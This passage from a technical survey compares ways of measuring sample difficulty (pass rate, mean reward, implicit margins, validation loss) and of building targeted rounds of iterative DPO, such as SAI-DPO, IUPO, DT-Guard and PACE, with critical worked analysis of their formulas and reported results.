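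The same error affects easy problems. A policy with a true pass rate of 90% on a problem gets all eight answers right 43% of the time, so the problem can look fully learned when it isn't.

Selecting the problems with the lowest scores introduces a bias, because some of them scored low by chance. A problem with a true pass rate of 50% has a 14% chance of yielding two or fewer right answers in eight attempts, so it can be mistaken for a hard one. Developers who later re-test only the selected problems will see some improvement even if the policy has not changed.

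Pass rate also depends on the verifier. If it checks only the final answer, it will accept a faulty calculation that happens to end in 408.

### Mean reward

Open-ended prompts often have no single right answer, so Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, estimate difficulty by averaging the reward-model scores of the policy's sampled answers. They chose ten samples per prompt because the distribution of averages looked almost the same with 20. They also cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as support, but its p-value below 0.05 is evidence that the two distributions differ. Even if the distributions were identical, individual prompts could still change rank, and selection depends on the ranking.

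Rewards are also difficult to compare across prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so a low average may reflect the type of prompt rather than poor answers. A set of mediocre answers can also have the same average as a mix of excellent and terrible ones, but only the mix gives DPO a clear contrast.

Despite these problems, the ranking seems to track difficulty. Xiao and colleagues took 200 prompts from each quarter of their ranking and used GPT-4o to rate each one's difficulty. They then sorted the ratings into four levels, which matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases.

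### Reward gaps and implicit margins

The measure that takes the least work for pairs is the gap between two existing quality ratings. Pang and colleagues use the ratings that language models gave the answers when the datasets were built. In both UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 chat pairs, and a set of 7,000 from Argilla, about half the pairs differ by less than 1.0. The number of pairs that count as hard depends heavily on the cut-off, since only 12% of UltraFeedback pairs differ by less than 0.5.

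The gap also depends on the rater. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared two reward models that perform similarly on a standard benchmark. Some pairs selected for their wide gap under one model had no clear winner under the other.

The implicit reward margin $u$ requires no reward model. However, if a round begins by replacing the reference with the current policy, $u$ is zero for every pair and cannot be used to identify hard samples. Developers then have to compare the policy with an older reference or take the margin from another model.

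Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute margins with the Llama-3 model from Dong and colleagues' iterative recipe, then train a different model on the pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that small margins produce large gradients. However, the model being trained starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so small margins under the Llama-3 model do not explain why the selected pairs should have larger gradients at the start.

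Researchers also differ in how they treat negative margins. Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so the pairs a model ranks most wrongly count as hardest. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ignore the sign, so a strongly wrong ranking counts as confident and therefore not hard.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, so the dataset listed the wrong answer as chosen. The policy favoured the correct answer, which gave the pair an implicit margin of −5.5. If hardness is measured by the signed margin, this mislabelled pair looks very hard.

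To avoid such pairs, Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward gap and select pairs with a high result. This pair scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset average of about 1.3. It would have scored 11.7 if they had kept the margin's negative sign. However, their measure also gives low scores to correctly labelled pairs that the policy confidently ranks wrongly, which are the errors that targeted rounds most need to correct.

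On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reward gaps and implicit margins, and some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative reward gaps. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, did correlate strongly with each other.

### Learned step and validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure how long a model takes to rank a pair correctly when it trains only on other pairs. If $u_t$ is the pair's implicit margin after training step $t$, the learned step is

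$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,t : u_{s} > \delta \ \text{ for all } s > t\,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4$$

The threshold is a modest margin of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability of preferring the chosen answer. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 held-out pairs over 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with two to nine billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in a similar order, even with different training data and random seeds.

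Checking every pair after every update takes too much compute for a full dataset, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss as a substitute. They split the data in half, train a DPO model on each half and calculate its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this for three random splits, for a total of six DPO runs, and average each pair's three losses. This average loss has a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learned step.

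For any single model, validation loss and the signed implicit margin $u$ rank pairs by difficulty in the same order, because $-\log\sigma(u)$ falls as $u$ rises. The advantage of validation loss is that the model has not trained on the pair, so it cannot have memorised it. But a wrong label also produces a high loss.

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the difficulty by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset. Performance did not recover, which suggests that most of those labels were right. A substantial minority could still have been wrong. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversing every label would have left 70% wrong.

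### Difficulty changes with the model

Some difficulty lies in the prompt itself. When Xiao and colleagues ranked prompts by mean reward for a Tulu model and a Llama model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.68. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both models. That is about 60% of each model's hardest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Difficulty labels from another model can miss what the model being trained finds hard. Rao and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to label mathematics problems by difficulty, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them from easy to hard. The trained model averaged 49.9% over eight tests, compared with 52.0% for untargeted rounds and 53.7% for rounds that used the model's own results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the run with outside labels also changed the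 order of the problems and the best run also targeted weak topics. The run with outside labels scored highest on two of the eight tests, MATH and AIME 2024.

Difficulty also changes as the same model learns. In the earlier ideal example, three rounds raised the pass rate from 10% to 69%, so a problem with about one right answer in eight samples at the start would have five or six by the end. In practice, Rao and colleagues also found that the number of hard problems fell over the rounds, with or without targeting. If developers measured difficulty only once, later rounds would target many problems the model had already learned.

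Updating the pass rate or mean reward takes little extra compute for prompts already in a round, because iterative DPO samples and scores new answers to them anyway. Updating the validation loss by Gao and colleagues' method would take another six DPO runs per round.

### The limits of implicit rewards

Implicit margins, validation loss and learned step all depend on the implicit reward, which often generalises less well than an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three models with two to seven billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on test data from the same source, which is close to chance, and in more than 90% on data from other sources. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by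 up to 7%.

The choice between an explicit and an implicit reward affected iterative DPO. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, starting from a one-shot DPO model that won 10.1% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model ranked the new answers, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that explicit preference models were more accurate than implicit ones on newly generated answers, even though both started from the same SFT model and used the same data.

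In their 2025 work, Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to wording. An update to an explicit reward model depends on the internal vectors for whole answers, which tend to encode meaning. An update to the implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer can lower that of a paraphrase. They tested this with six models of one to eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
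|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward sometimes does better, as it did by almost ten points on mathematics and code after training on chat. On familiar chat data, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points, while Lin and colleagues found almost none.

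Wording had an extreme effect in a smaller experiment, in which Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. A selection method that used the signed margin would have classed the paraphrased pairs as very hard, although the models had already learned the same comparison in other words.

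A policy's own margin on a pair predicts how heavily DPO will weight that pair, provided the margin and the DPO loss use the same reference model. The margin is weaker evidence that the two answers are close in quality or that the policy lacks a skill, because unfamiliar wording can produce the same margin. This is a particular problem in iterative DPO, where every round introduces newly worded answers.

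## How is a round aimed at the model's errors built?

To build a targeted round, developers need an efficient way to find the current policy's errors, a rule for choosing prompts that resemble them, and a way to turn new answers into preference pairs. SAI-DPO (self-aware iterative data persistent optimisation), the method for which Rao and colleagues developed their pass-rate measure of difficulty, covers all three.

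### One round of SAI-DPO

SAI-DPO starts from a pool of 400,000 mathematics problems and sorts them into topics once, before the first round. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model lists the knowledge each problem requires, such as trigonometric functions or prime factorisation. A small embedding model turns each list into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. Rao and colleagues tried four different numbers of topics and found that 150 worked best.

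Each round then has eight steps:

1. Draw a probe set of about 1% of the pool, keeping the topics in their usual proportions.
2. Sample eight answers to each probe problem from the current policy and check the final answers.
3. Remove the problems that the policy always solves or never solves.
4. Rank the remaining problems by difficulty and put the hardest half in an error set, $E$.
5. Give each topic a weight that rises with its number of problems in $E$, and use the weights to select problems from the whole pool.
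6. Sample eight answers to each selected problem, again remove those that the policy always or never solves, and pair one random right answer with one random wrong answer.
7. Keep the hardest 70% of these problems.
8. Train the policy on their pairs with DPO.

The probe set contains about 4,000 problems, an average of 27 per topic, and requires 32,000 answers. Rao and colleagues estimate that this adds less than 1% to the time, but at their reported speed of 2,000 items in ten minutes, the probe would take about 20 minutes, or 6% of a 5.3-hour round. Their main experiment ran for eight rounds and produced 48,000 pairs, about 6,000 per round.

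The error set leaves out problems the policy never solves, even though these are its clearest failures. By definition, it also contains half of the solvable range, however good the policy is. It therefore shows which topics are weak relative to others, but not how many errors the policy makes.

### How the topic weights work

Let $|C_i|$ be the number of problems in topic $i$, $N$ the size of the pool and $|C_i \cap E|$ the number of the topic's probe problems in the error set. SAI-DPO first computes the topic's share of the pool, $P(i)$, and multiplies it by the error count plus one. It then normalises the result and divides it by the size of the topic, which gives a weight $w_i$ for each problem in the topic:

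$$P(i) = \frac{|C_i|}{N}, \qquad W(i) = P(i)\,\big(|C_i \cap E| + 1\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\cdot\frac{W(i)}{\sum_k W(k)}$$

According to the paper, the division by topic size ensures that hard problems in small topics still receive attention. But $P(i)$ already contains the factor $|C_i|$, so the division only cancels it:

$$w_i = \frac{|C_i \cap E| + 1}{\sum_k |C_k|\,\big(|C_k \cap E| + 1\big)}$$

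Because the denominator is the same for every problem, each problem's weight is proportional to its topic's error count plus one. Large topics tend to have higher error counts because the probe contains more of their problems.

Suppose a pool of 11,000 problems has three topics, and the probe covers 1% of each. The policy never solves any of the geometry problems.

| | Algebra | Probability | Geometry |
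|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the pool | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Problems in the probe | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Always solved | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Never solved | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Solvable range | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| In the error set $E$ | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Relative weight of each problem | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of the pool | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Share of a weighted random draw | 93.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

Only 10% of the algebra problems in the probe are in the error set, compared with 40% of the probability problems. Yet each algebra problem gets twice the weight of a probability problem. In a weighted random draw, probability would make up 5.2% of the round, less than the 9.1% it would get if developers ignored difficulty. Geometry, which the policy cannot solve, gets the lowest possible weight.

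The selection rule strengthens this imbalance. The paper describes the weights as sampling probabilities, but it sorts problems by weight, then by difficulty, and takes the top of the list. If a round had room for 550 problems, all of them would be algebra. The real rounds would also concentrate on a few topics. With 150 topics in a pool of 400,000 problems, the average topic has about 2,700, so a round of 20,000 would cover only seven or eight topics of average size, and fewer if the largest came first. The "+1" in the formula is meant to give every topic a chance of being selected, but it does not do this when the list is sorted.

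SAI-DPO sorts problems by difficulty, which it measures from the policy's own answers, but the current policy has answered only the 1% of problems in the probe. The paper does not explain how the other 99% get a difficulty score before selection.

Rao and colleagues say they deliberately use absolute error counts to maintain performance on the most common topics. This makes sense if the aim is to raise the average score on problems like those in the pool. In the example, the whole pool would contain about 900 algebra problems of the kind in the error set, and about 400 probability problems. Counts are also less erratic than rates when topics are small, since 4 errors in 10 problems are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between 12% and 74%. But this design does not concentrate training on the policy's weakest topics, although Rao and colleagues promise this elsewhere in the paper.

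Developers who want to target weak topics could rank them by error rate, after pulling each rate towards the overall average to reduce noise. For instance, they could add ten imaginary probe problems to each topic and assume the overall error rate of 11.8% on them. Probability would then come first, with an adjusted rate of 26%, followed by algebra at 10%. Geometry would still come last, at 6%, unless never-solved problems also counted as errors.

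### Where the chosen answer comes from when the policy has none

When the policy never solves a prompt, DPO has several answers to use as rejected but none to use as chosen. SAI-DPO drops such prompts for the round, along with some that the policy failed only by chance. Pang and colleagues, in their untargeted rounds, instead used the human-written solution as the chosen answer. Three later methods extend or replace this idea.

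IUPO, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, applied to mathematics, code and database queries, takes chosen answers from three places. It samples ten answers per problem from the current policy and ten from the same model as it was before SFT. It then forms three kinds of pair:

- "Unlearned" pairs set the reference solution against a wrong answer from the policy.
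- "Mis-learned" pairs set a right answer from the earlier model against a wrong answer from the policy.
- "Well-learned" pairs set a right answer from the policy against one of its wrong answers.

The earlier model is useful because SFT can damage a skill. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B solved 59.2% of HumanEval's short programming problems before SFT and only 40.9% afterwards. The earlier model could presumably still supply correct answers to some of the problems that the model could no longer solve after SFT.

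Despite its name, the "unlearned" category includes problems that the policy sometimes solves. The published algorithm pairs the reference solution with every wrong answer, even if the policy's other nine answers were right. If the policy gets $c$ of its ten answers right and the earlier model gets $n$ right, the algorithm produces $(10-c)(1+n+c)$ pairs. A problem that neither model ever solves gives 10 pairs, while one that the policy solves five times gives at least 30. Without a limit on pairs per problem, moderately hard problems would therefore outnumber the hardest ones in the training data.

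IUPO also changes the loss. For each token, it computes $\Delta$, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens, and lowers $\Delta$ for the few tokens that follow an uncertain one. It then replaces each token's probability $\pi$ with $\pi\Delta$, whose logarithm is $\log\pi + \log\Delta$. If training treats $\Delta$ as a constant, this changes how heavily DPO weights the whole pair but not how it weights individual tokens relative to each other. The paper's gradient analysis instead multiplies $\log\pi$ by $\Delta$, which would weight tokens individually. In either case, comparing full IUPO with plain DPO mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the data.

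DT-Guard uses a different training method for prompts that the policy never solves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or borderline. After a first stage of SFT, the model classified each training example three times, and the number of correct results decided what happened next:

- With three correct results, the example was skipped.
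- With one or two, it went to DPO, which paired the model's correct outputs with its incorrect ones.
- With none, it went to another stage of SFT on written reasoning that led to the right label.

Liu and colleagues reason that DPO suits a model that can produce the right answer but does so inconsistently, whereas a model that never produces it needs to see an example. Treating these cases differently avoids pairing an outside answer with the model's own. However, with only three attempts, a model that is right half the time on an example will get all three wrong in 12.5% of cases and all three right in another 12.5%. With three labels to choose from, random guessing also gives at least one correct result in three attempts 70% of the time. A lucky guess sends the example to DPO, where the reasoning behind the guess becomes part of the chosen answer.

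DT-Guard sorts its examples only once, before the extra SFT stage, so it makes a single targeted pass. SFT then changes the model, and some of the errors in the pairs may already be gone when DPO begins. In a repeated version, developers would sort the examples again after each stage and could then use DPO on those that SFT had moved from no correct results to one or two.

PACE (proximal alignment via corrective exploration) asks the policy to repair its own failed attempts. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, designed it as an alternative to taking many samples in search of a rare right answer. In their view, the more attempts a right answer takes, the more likely it is to rest on faulty reasoning. PACE therefore takes only two samples per problem:

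1. If both are right, discard the problem.
2. If one is right, pair it with the wrong one.
3. If both are wrong, show the policy the problem, one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and ask for a correct solution.
4. Remove the final answer from the new solution and let the policy complete it again. Keep the solution only if the policy arrives at the correct answer.
5. Use the repaired solution as the chosen answer and the more probable of the two failed attempts as the rejected one.

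PACE draws 40,000 problems at random in each of the four rounds, so it targets errors only through the pairs it builds. If a problem has a 10% pass rate, the model's two attempts both fail 81% of the time and lead to a repair, while at a 90% pass rate both succeed 81% of the time and PACE discards the problem. Not counting the check in step 4, PACE generates two or three answers per problem, compared with 16 for the baseline that uses the most compute.

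The number of repairs that survive depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B, PACE produced an average of 10,717 pairs per round, against 3,479 for a loop with two samples and no repairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6,197 and 5,246. Llama is weaker at mathematics and failed more often, yet repairs added far fewer pairs. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to explain a solution even when it has the answer.

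A faulty solution can pass the check in step 4 if it states the result just before the final line, because the policy then only has to copy it. The check is therefore weaker than Rao, Yu and colleagues suggest when they describe it as showing that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. Their examples include a repaired solution that still contains minor logical errors.

The published algorithm also doesn't always pair a repaired solution with the attempt it repairs. It repairs the first failed attempt but uses whichever attempt is more probable under the policy as the rejected answer, and that may be the second. The two answers may then follow different approaches, which makes the contrast between them less specific to one mistake.

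| Method | Samples per prompt | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI-DPO | 8 | Drop | Pair one right and one wrong answer, then keep the hardest 70% | Drop |
| IUPO | 10, plus 10 from the earlier model | Pair wrong answers with the reference solution or the earlier model's right answers | Same, plus pairs from the policy's own answers | No pairs |
| DT-Guard | 3 | SFT | DPO on right and wrong outputs | Skip |
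| PACE | 2 | Repair, check, then pair | Pair the right and the wrong answer | Discard |

The source of the chosen answer affects what the policy learns from the pair. A human-written solution may differ from the policy's answer in style, length and notation as well as in correctness, and DPO trains on all of these differences. An answer from the earlier model is usually closer in style. A repaired solution comes from the current policy, but the policy was given the answer and might have been very unlikely to produce that solution otherwise. Only SFT on the missing solution avoids contrasting a chosen answer with a rejected one, but it trains the policy on text it did not write.

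### How to make the rejected answer a near miss

SAI-DPO picks the wrong answer in each pair at random, so a hard prompt can still produce an easy pair. Developers who want hard negatives have to search for or generate them.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, searched for them with a verifier that measures how a solution is wrong. It compares each solution with a reference and gives it six error scores. The total, which they call wrongness, is a weighted sum:

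| Error score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the result matches the reference | 0.25 |
| Logic | Contradictions between steps | 0.20 |
| Symbolic | Wrong formulas and, less heavily, arithmetic slips | 0.15 |
| Meaning | How far the steps drift from the reference steps | 0.15 |
| Structure | Missing or redundant steps | 0.15 |
| Order | Steps in an implausible sequence | 0.10 |

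In one of their examples, John buys four notebooks at \$3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a \$20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as \$10.80, but then subtracts the original \$12 from \$20 and gives the change as \$8.00 instead of \$9.20. Its final-answer score is 1.0, its logic score is 0.41, and its other four scores are at most 0.12. With the weights above, its wrongness is 0.37.

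Lu and colleagues count a solution as a near miss if its wrongness is between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one of its logical or structural scores is high. They began with about 600,000 solutions and removed broken outputs, which left 520,000. They then removed clearly correct solutions, which left 380,000, and hopeless ones, which left 280,000. They built about 10,000 pairs from the remaining solutions. Scoring all 600,000 would take about 100 hours on one processor at the reported 0.6 seconds per solution.

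The lower limit excludes some nearly correct solutions. A solution that is perfect except for its final answer has a wrongness of only 0.25, so it may not qualify. A solution with the right final answer can qualify if its reasoning is poor enough, which lets DPO penalise lucky guesses. DPO could also penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, since three of the six scores measure how closely the steps match.

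As in IUPO, more than the data changes. Lu and colleagues also weight each pair in the loss. The weight rises with how wrong the answer is and falls with the policy's confidence in it. This works against their selection rule, which favours wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. They limit each weight to between half and twice the average.

This procedure also runs only once. A seven-billion-parameter model generates the solutions, while the model being trained has 1.5 billion parameters, so the pairs contain another model's near misses. To use the verifier in a targeted round, developers would apply it to new answers from the current policy, which Lu and colleagues leave for future work.

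A model can also generate near misses on request. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for two answers to each prompt, one worth 10 out of 10 and one worth a lower score. They used the first as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one, without a reward model or judge. Over three rounds, they raised the lower score from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (9 in one passage of the paper), so that the two answers became more alike as the policy improved.

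They compared this schedule with one that requested a 3 in every round. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Round | Lower score stays at 3 | Lower score rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 25.9% |

Both versions used the same number of rounds and the same loss (a variant of DPO called SimPO), so the 2.2-point difference in the third round comes from the preference pairs. This is a small difference for a single model, and the benchmark result of the version with a fixed score changed by almost a point between rounds with no clear trend. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the final scores were 6.0 and 5.9 out of 10.

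Xu and colleagues checked the requests with a separate reward model and found that asking for a higher score produced better answers on average. In any given pair, the chosen answer can still be worse than the rejected one, and this becomes more likely as the requested scores get closer. The schedule makes pairs harder over time, but it is the same for every prompt and does not depend on what the policy gets wrong.

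### A general algorithm

These methods fit into one procedure. It takes a starting policy $\pi_0$, a pool of prompts, a verifier and a number of samples $K$. Round $t$ then runs as follows:

1. Probe: sample $K$ answers from $\pi_{t-1}$ to a small random set of prompts and record each pass rate.
2. Target: use the results to decide which topics or kinds of prompt the round should emphasise.
3. Select: draw most of the round's prompts by these weights and the rest at random.
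4. Sample: collect $K$ answers to each selected prompt and count the right ones, $c$.
5. Build the data:
   - If $0 < c < K$, pair a right answer with a wrong one, preferably a near miss.
   - If $c = 0$, postpone the prompt, use it for SFT, or find a chosen answer elsewhere.
   - If $c = K$, drop the prompt or set it aside for replay.
6. Filter: remove pairs with doubtful labels and, if there are enough pairs, the easiest prompts.
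7. Train: run DPO from $\pi_{t-1}$, with either $\pi_{t-1}$ or $\pi_0$ as the reference.
8. Test: measure the new policy on a fixed set of held-out prompts, then stop or begin the next round.

The random share in step 3, which is not part of SAI-DPO, gives every topic a chance to appear, including those where the probe happened to find no errors. It also shows whether the policy is getting worse outside the targeted areas.

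**What to target.** Targeting topics takes the least compute, because developers can use a probe of a few thousand prompts to choose among hundreds of thousands. But a topic is only a rough guide to difficulty, and most algebra problems in the example above were easy. Targeting individual prompts is more precise, but the policy has to answer every candidate first. SAI-DPO combines the two, using topics to select problems and pass rates to choose which of those to keep. Developers can add near misses to any of these schemes to target the preference pair as well.

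Postponing prompts that the policy never solves is the safest choice when the verifier or the reference answers are unreliable, because the recorded answer may be wrong. Postponement works only if the prompts return later. SAI-DPO's weights keep a topic that the policy never solves at the bottom of the list until training on other topics makes some of its problems solvable. SFT and reference solutions can introduce a missing skill directly, but they need written solutions. PACE needs only the final answers and a policy strong enough to work backwards from them.

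SAI-DPO, DT-Guard and PACE leave out prompts that the policy already solves, while IUPO's algorithm keeps the pairs from earlier rounds and adds new ones. Pairs that the policy has already learned have little effect in IUPO, because it never updates its reference. Replacing the reference every round would give these pairs the same starting weight as new errors. To replay a prompt that the policy now always solves, developers also need an old wrong answer, because the new answers are all right and cannot form a right–wrong pair.

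**When to stop.** Rao and colleagues expect the supply of difficult data to shrink as the policy improves, until performance levels off and the process ends, but they ran a fixed eight rounds. PACE used four and IUPO three. The supply of pairs shrinks both when the policy always solves a problem and when it stops solving it, so developers need to count these cases separately. Pass rates on the targeted prompts are also unreliable, because each round selects different prompts and some of them looked hard only by chance. A fixed random test set avoids both problems if it is large enough. With 1,000 problems, one answer to each and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a one-point gain in a late round may be due to chance.

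## Does aiming at hard samples beat one-shot DPO, untargeted rounds and reinforcement learning?

In mathematics, targeted rounds have beaten untargeted ones by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is usually much less than the untargeted rounds gain. The evidence that targeted rounds beat one-shot DPO is weaker, because the studies comparing them change other things besides the choice of data. Targeted rounds have not beaten online reinforcement learning on accuracy, although iterative DPO can come close to it with less hardware.

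### Targeted against untargeted rounds

The cleanest comparison is by Rao and colleagues, who ran SAI-DPO and an untargeted version of iterative DPO for eight rounds each on the same pool of math problems. The untargeted version drew 20,000 problems at random each round. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks and three random seeds. The last column excludes the two smallest benchmarks, the contests AIME24 and AMC23.

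| Starting model | Before DPO | Untargeted | Targeted | Gain from targeting | Same, without the two contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 26.9 | 28.7 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.4 | 52.0 | 53.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 58.4 | 59.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Untargeted rounds produced between 55% and 87% of the total improvement. There was no one-shot run, so we can't tell how much of this came from DPO itself and how much from repeating it. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the split. One round raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 62.7, and two more raised it to 65.8. The researchers also retrained the reward model between rounds, so repetition may not explain all of the last 3.1 points.

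The averages in Rao and colleagues' main comparison varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.4, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the advantage of targeting. The choice of test questions is a bigger concern, because AIME24, with 30 questions, and AMC23, with 40, each count as much towards the average as GSM8K, with 1,319. These two contests account for 55% to 76% of the gain from targeting. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, targeting raised the AIME24 score from 19.4 to 23.7, a difference of little more than one question.

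Rao and colleagues sampled eight answers to each contest question, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having so few questions. With 30 questions and an accuracy of 20%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, though it is smaller for the difference between two models tested on the same questions.

### Topics and difficulty

SAI-DPO targets both weak topics and hard problems. Rao and colleagues removed each part in turn on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

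| | Topics ignored | Topics targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty ignored | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Difficulty targeted | 51.4 | 53.7 |

Selecting for difficulty without topics did slightly worse than random selection. Difficulty helped only in combination with topics, where it added 1.2 points.

Differences of about half a point in these tests may be noise, since Rao and colleagues give no standard deviations for them. For instance, removing answer length lowered the score by 0.6 points, even though length only breaks ties that remain after pass rate and step count. Removing the pass rate alone also lowered the score more (1.6 points) than removing all the difficulty measures together (1.2 points).

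The benefit of topics depends heavily on how developers define them. The average score was 53.7 with 150 topics, but only 52.1 with 50 and 52.3 with 250, which removed almost all of the lead over untargeted rounds. Labelling the topics with a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the average to 52.4, while a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 54.4. Rao and colleagues compared these settings on the same eight benchmarks as the main results, so 53.7 may be slightly inflated because it is the best of several attempts at the number of topics. The gains on the other starting models still suggest that targeting has some real effect.

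More difficulty was not always better. When Rao and colleagues trained persistently on the same hardest problems, with the same total amount of data, the average fell to 50.1, below untargeted rounds. They also varied which of the new preference pairs to keep:

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 34,000 | 43.3 |
| Hardest half | 34,000 | 52.1 |
| Hardest 70% of the solvable range | 48,000 | 53.7 |
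| Whole solvable range | 67,000 | 53.8 |

Training only on easy problems lowered accuracy the most. Dropping the easiest 30% used less data without raising accuracy, and keeping only the hardest half lowered it. The models in the last two rows have nearly the same average score, but the one trained on the whole solvable range scored 34.3 on AIME24, against 23.7 for standard SAI-DPO, and averaged 1.4 points less on the other seven tests.

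The benefit of targeting does not depend on the DPO loss. When Rao and colleagues used rejection sampling instead, targeted data raised the average score from 47.1 to 50.1, a larger gain than with DPO. When the data were chosen the same way, DPO scored 3.6 to 4.9 points higher than rejection sampling, so the training method mattered more than the targeting.

### One-shot DPO

IUPO provides a comparison with one-shot DPO, but it changes the loss as well as the data. Li and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks of database queries, code and mathematics:

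| Training of Llama-3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 54.5 |
| One-shot DPO | 53.9 |
| IUPO, round 1 | 56.1 |
| IUPO, round 2 | 57.0 |
| IUPO, round 3 | 57.4 |

One-shot DPO left the model slightly worse than SFT. IUPO beat one-shot DPO by 2.2 points after one round and by 3.5 points after three. IUPO had the 2.2-point lead before any repetition, so that part must come from the changed loss, the way of building pairs, or both.

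Li and colleagues ran their method without the changed loss, but its scores match one-shot DPO on all four groups of tasks. This run therefore seems to have dropped the repetition too, which leaves no test of repeated plain DPO. Another run left out the pairs that contrast a reference solution with the policy's wrong answers, which target missing skills most directly. Scores fell by about one point on each set of database queries and by only 0.1 points on code and on mathematics.

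Using more samples in a single round produced much of the gain that later rounds added. Averaged over three of the benchmarks, one standard round scored 52.6, one round with three times as many samples scored 53.9, and three rounds scored 54.1. Li and colleagues nevertheless attribute the improvement mainly to repetition. This comparison uses a three-round HumanEval score of 47.0, but their main results report 49.0. Using the higher score would raise the three-round average to 54.7 and strengthen their case.

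HumanEval also accounts for half of IUPO's final lead over one-shot DPO. The final score of 49.0 is about ten points below the model's score before SFT, so part of IUPO's advantage may come from recovering performance lost during SFT. On Mistral-7B, where HumanEval also improved most, three rounds beat one-shot DPO by 2.1 points.

DT-Guard, the safety classifier, was trained with only one pass through its hard examples. Liu and colleagues measured its F1, which combines the share of harmful content the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Its average F1 over 17 benchmarks was 0.860 after the first SFT stage, 0.864 after further SFT on examples the model always got wrong, and 0.878 after DPO on examples it sometimes got right.

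The DPO stage thus brought the larger gain of the two, but there is no comparison with DPO on randomly chosen pairs, no second round and no report of variation between seeds. DPO also reversed most of the harm done by the extra SFT before it. On prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous and their harmful counterparts, F1 fell from 0.936 to 0.867 after the extra SFT and recovered to 0.929 after DPO.

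Lu and colleagues did include random pairs when they tested hard negatives. They trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same number of DPO steps on either random right–wrong pairs or pairs selected by their verifier:

| Starting model | MATH: before | MATH: random | MATH: hard | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: random | GSM8K: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
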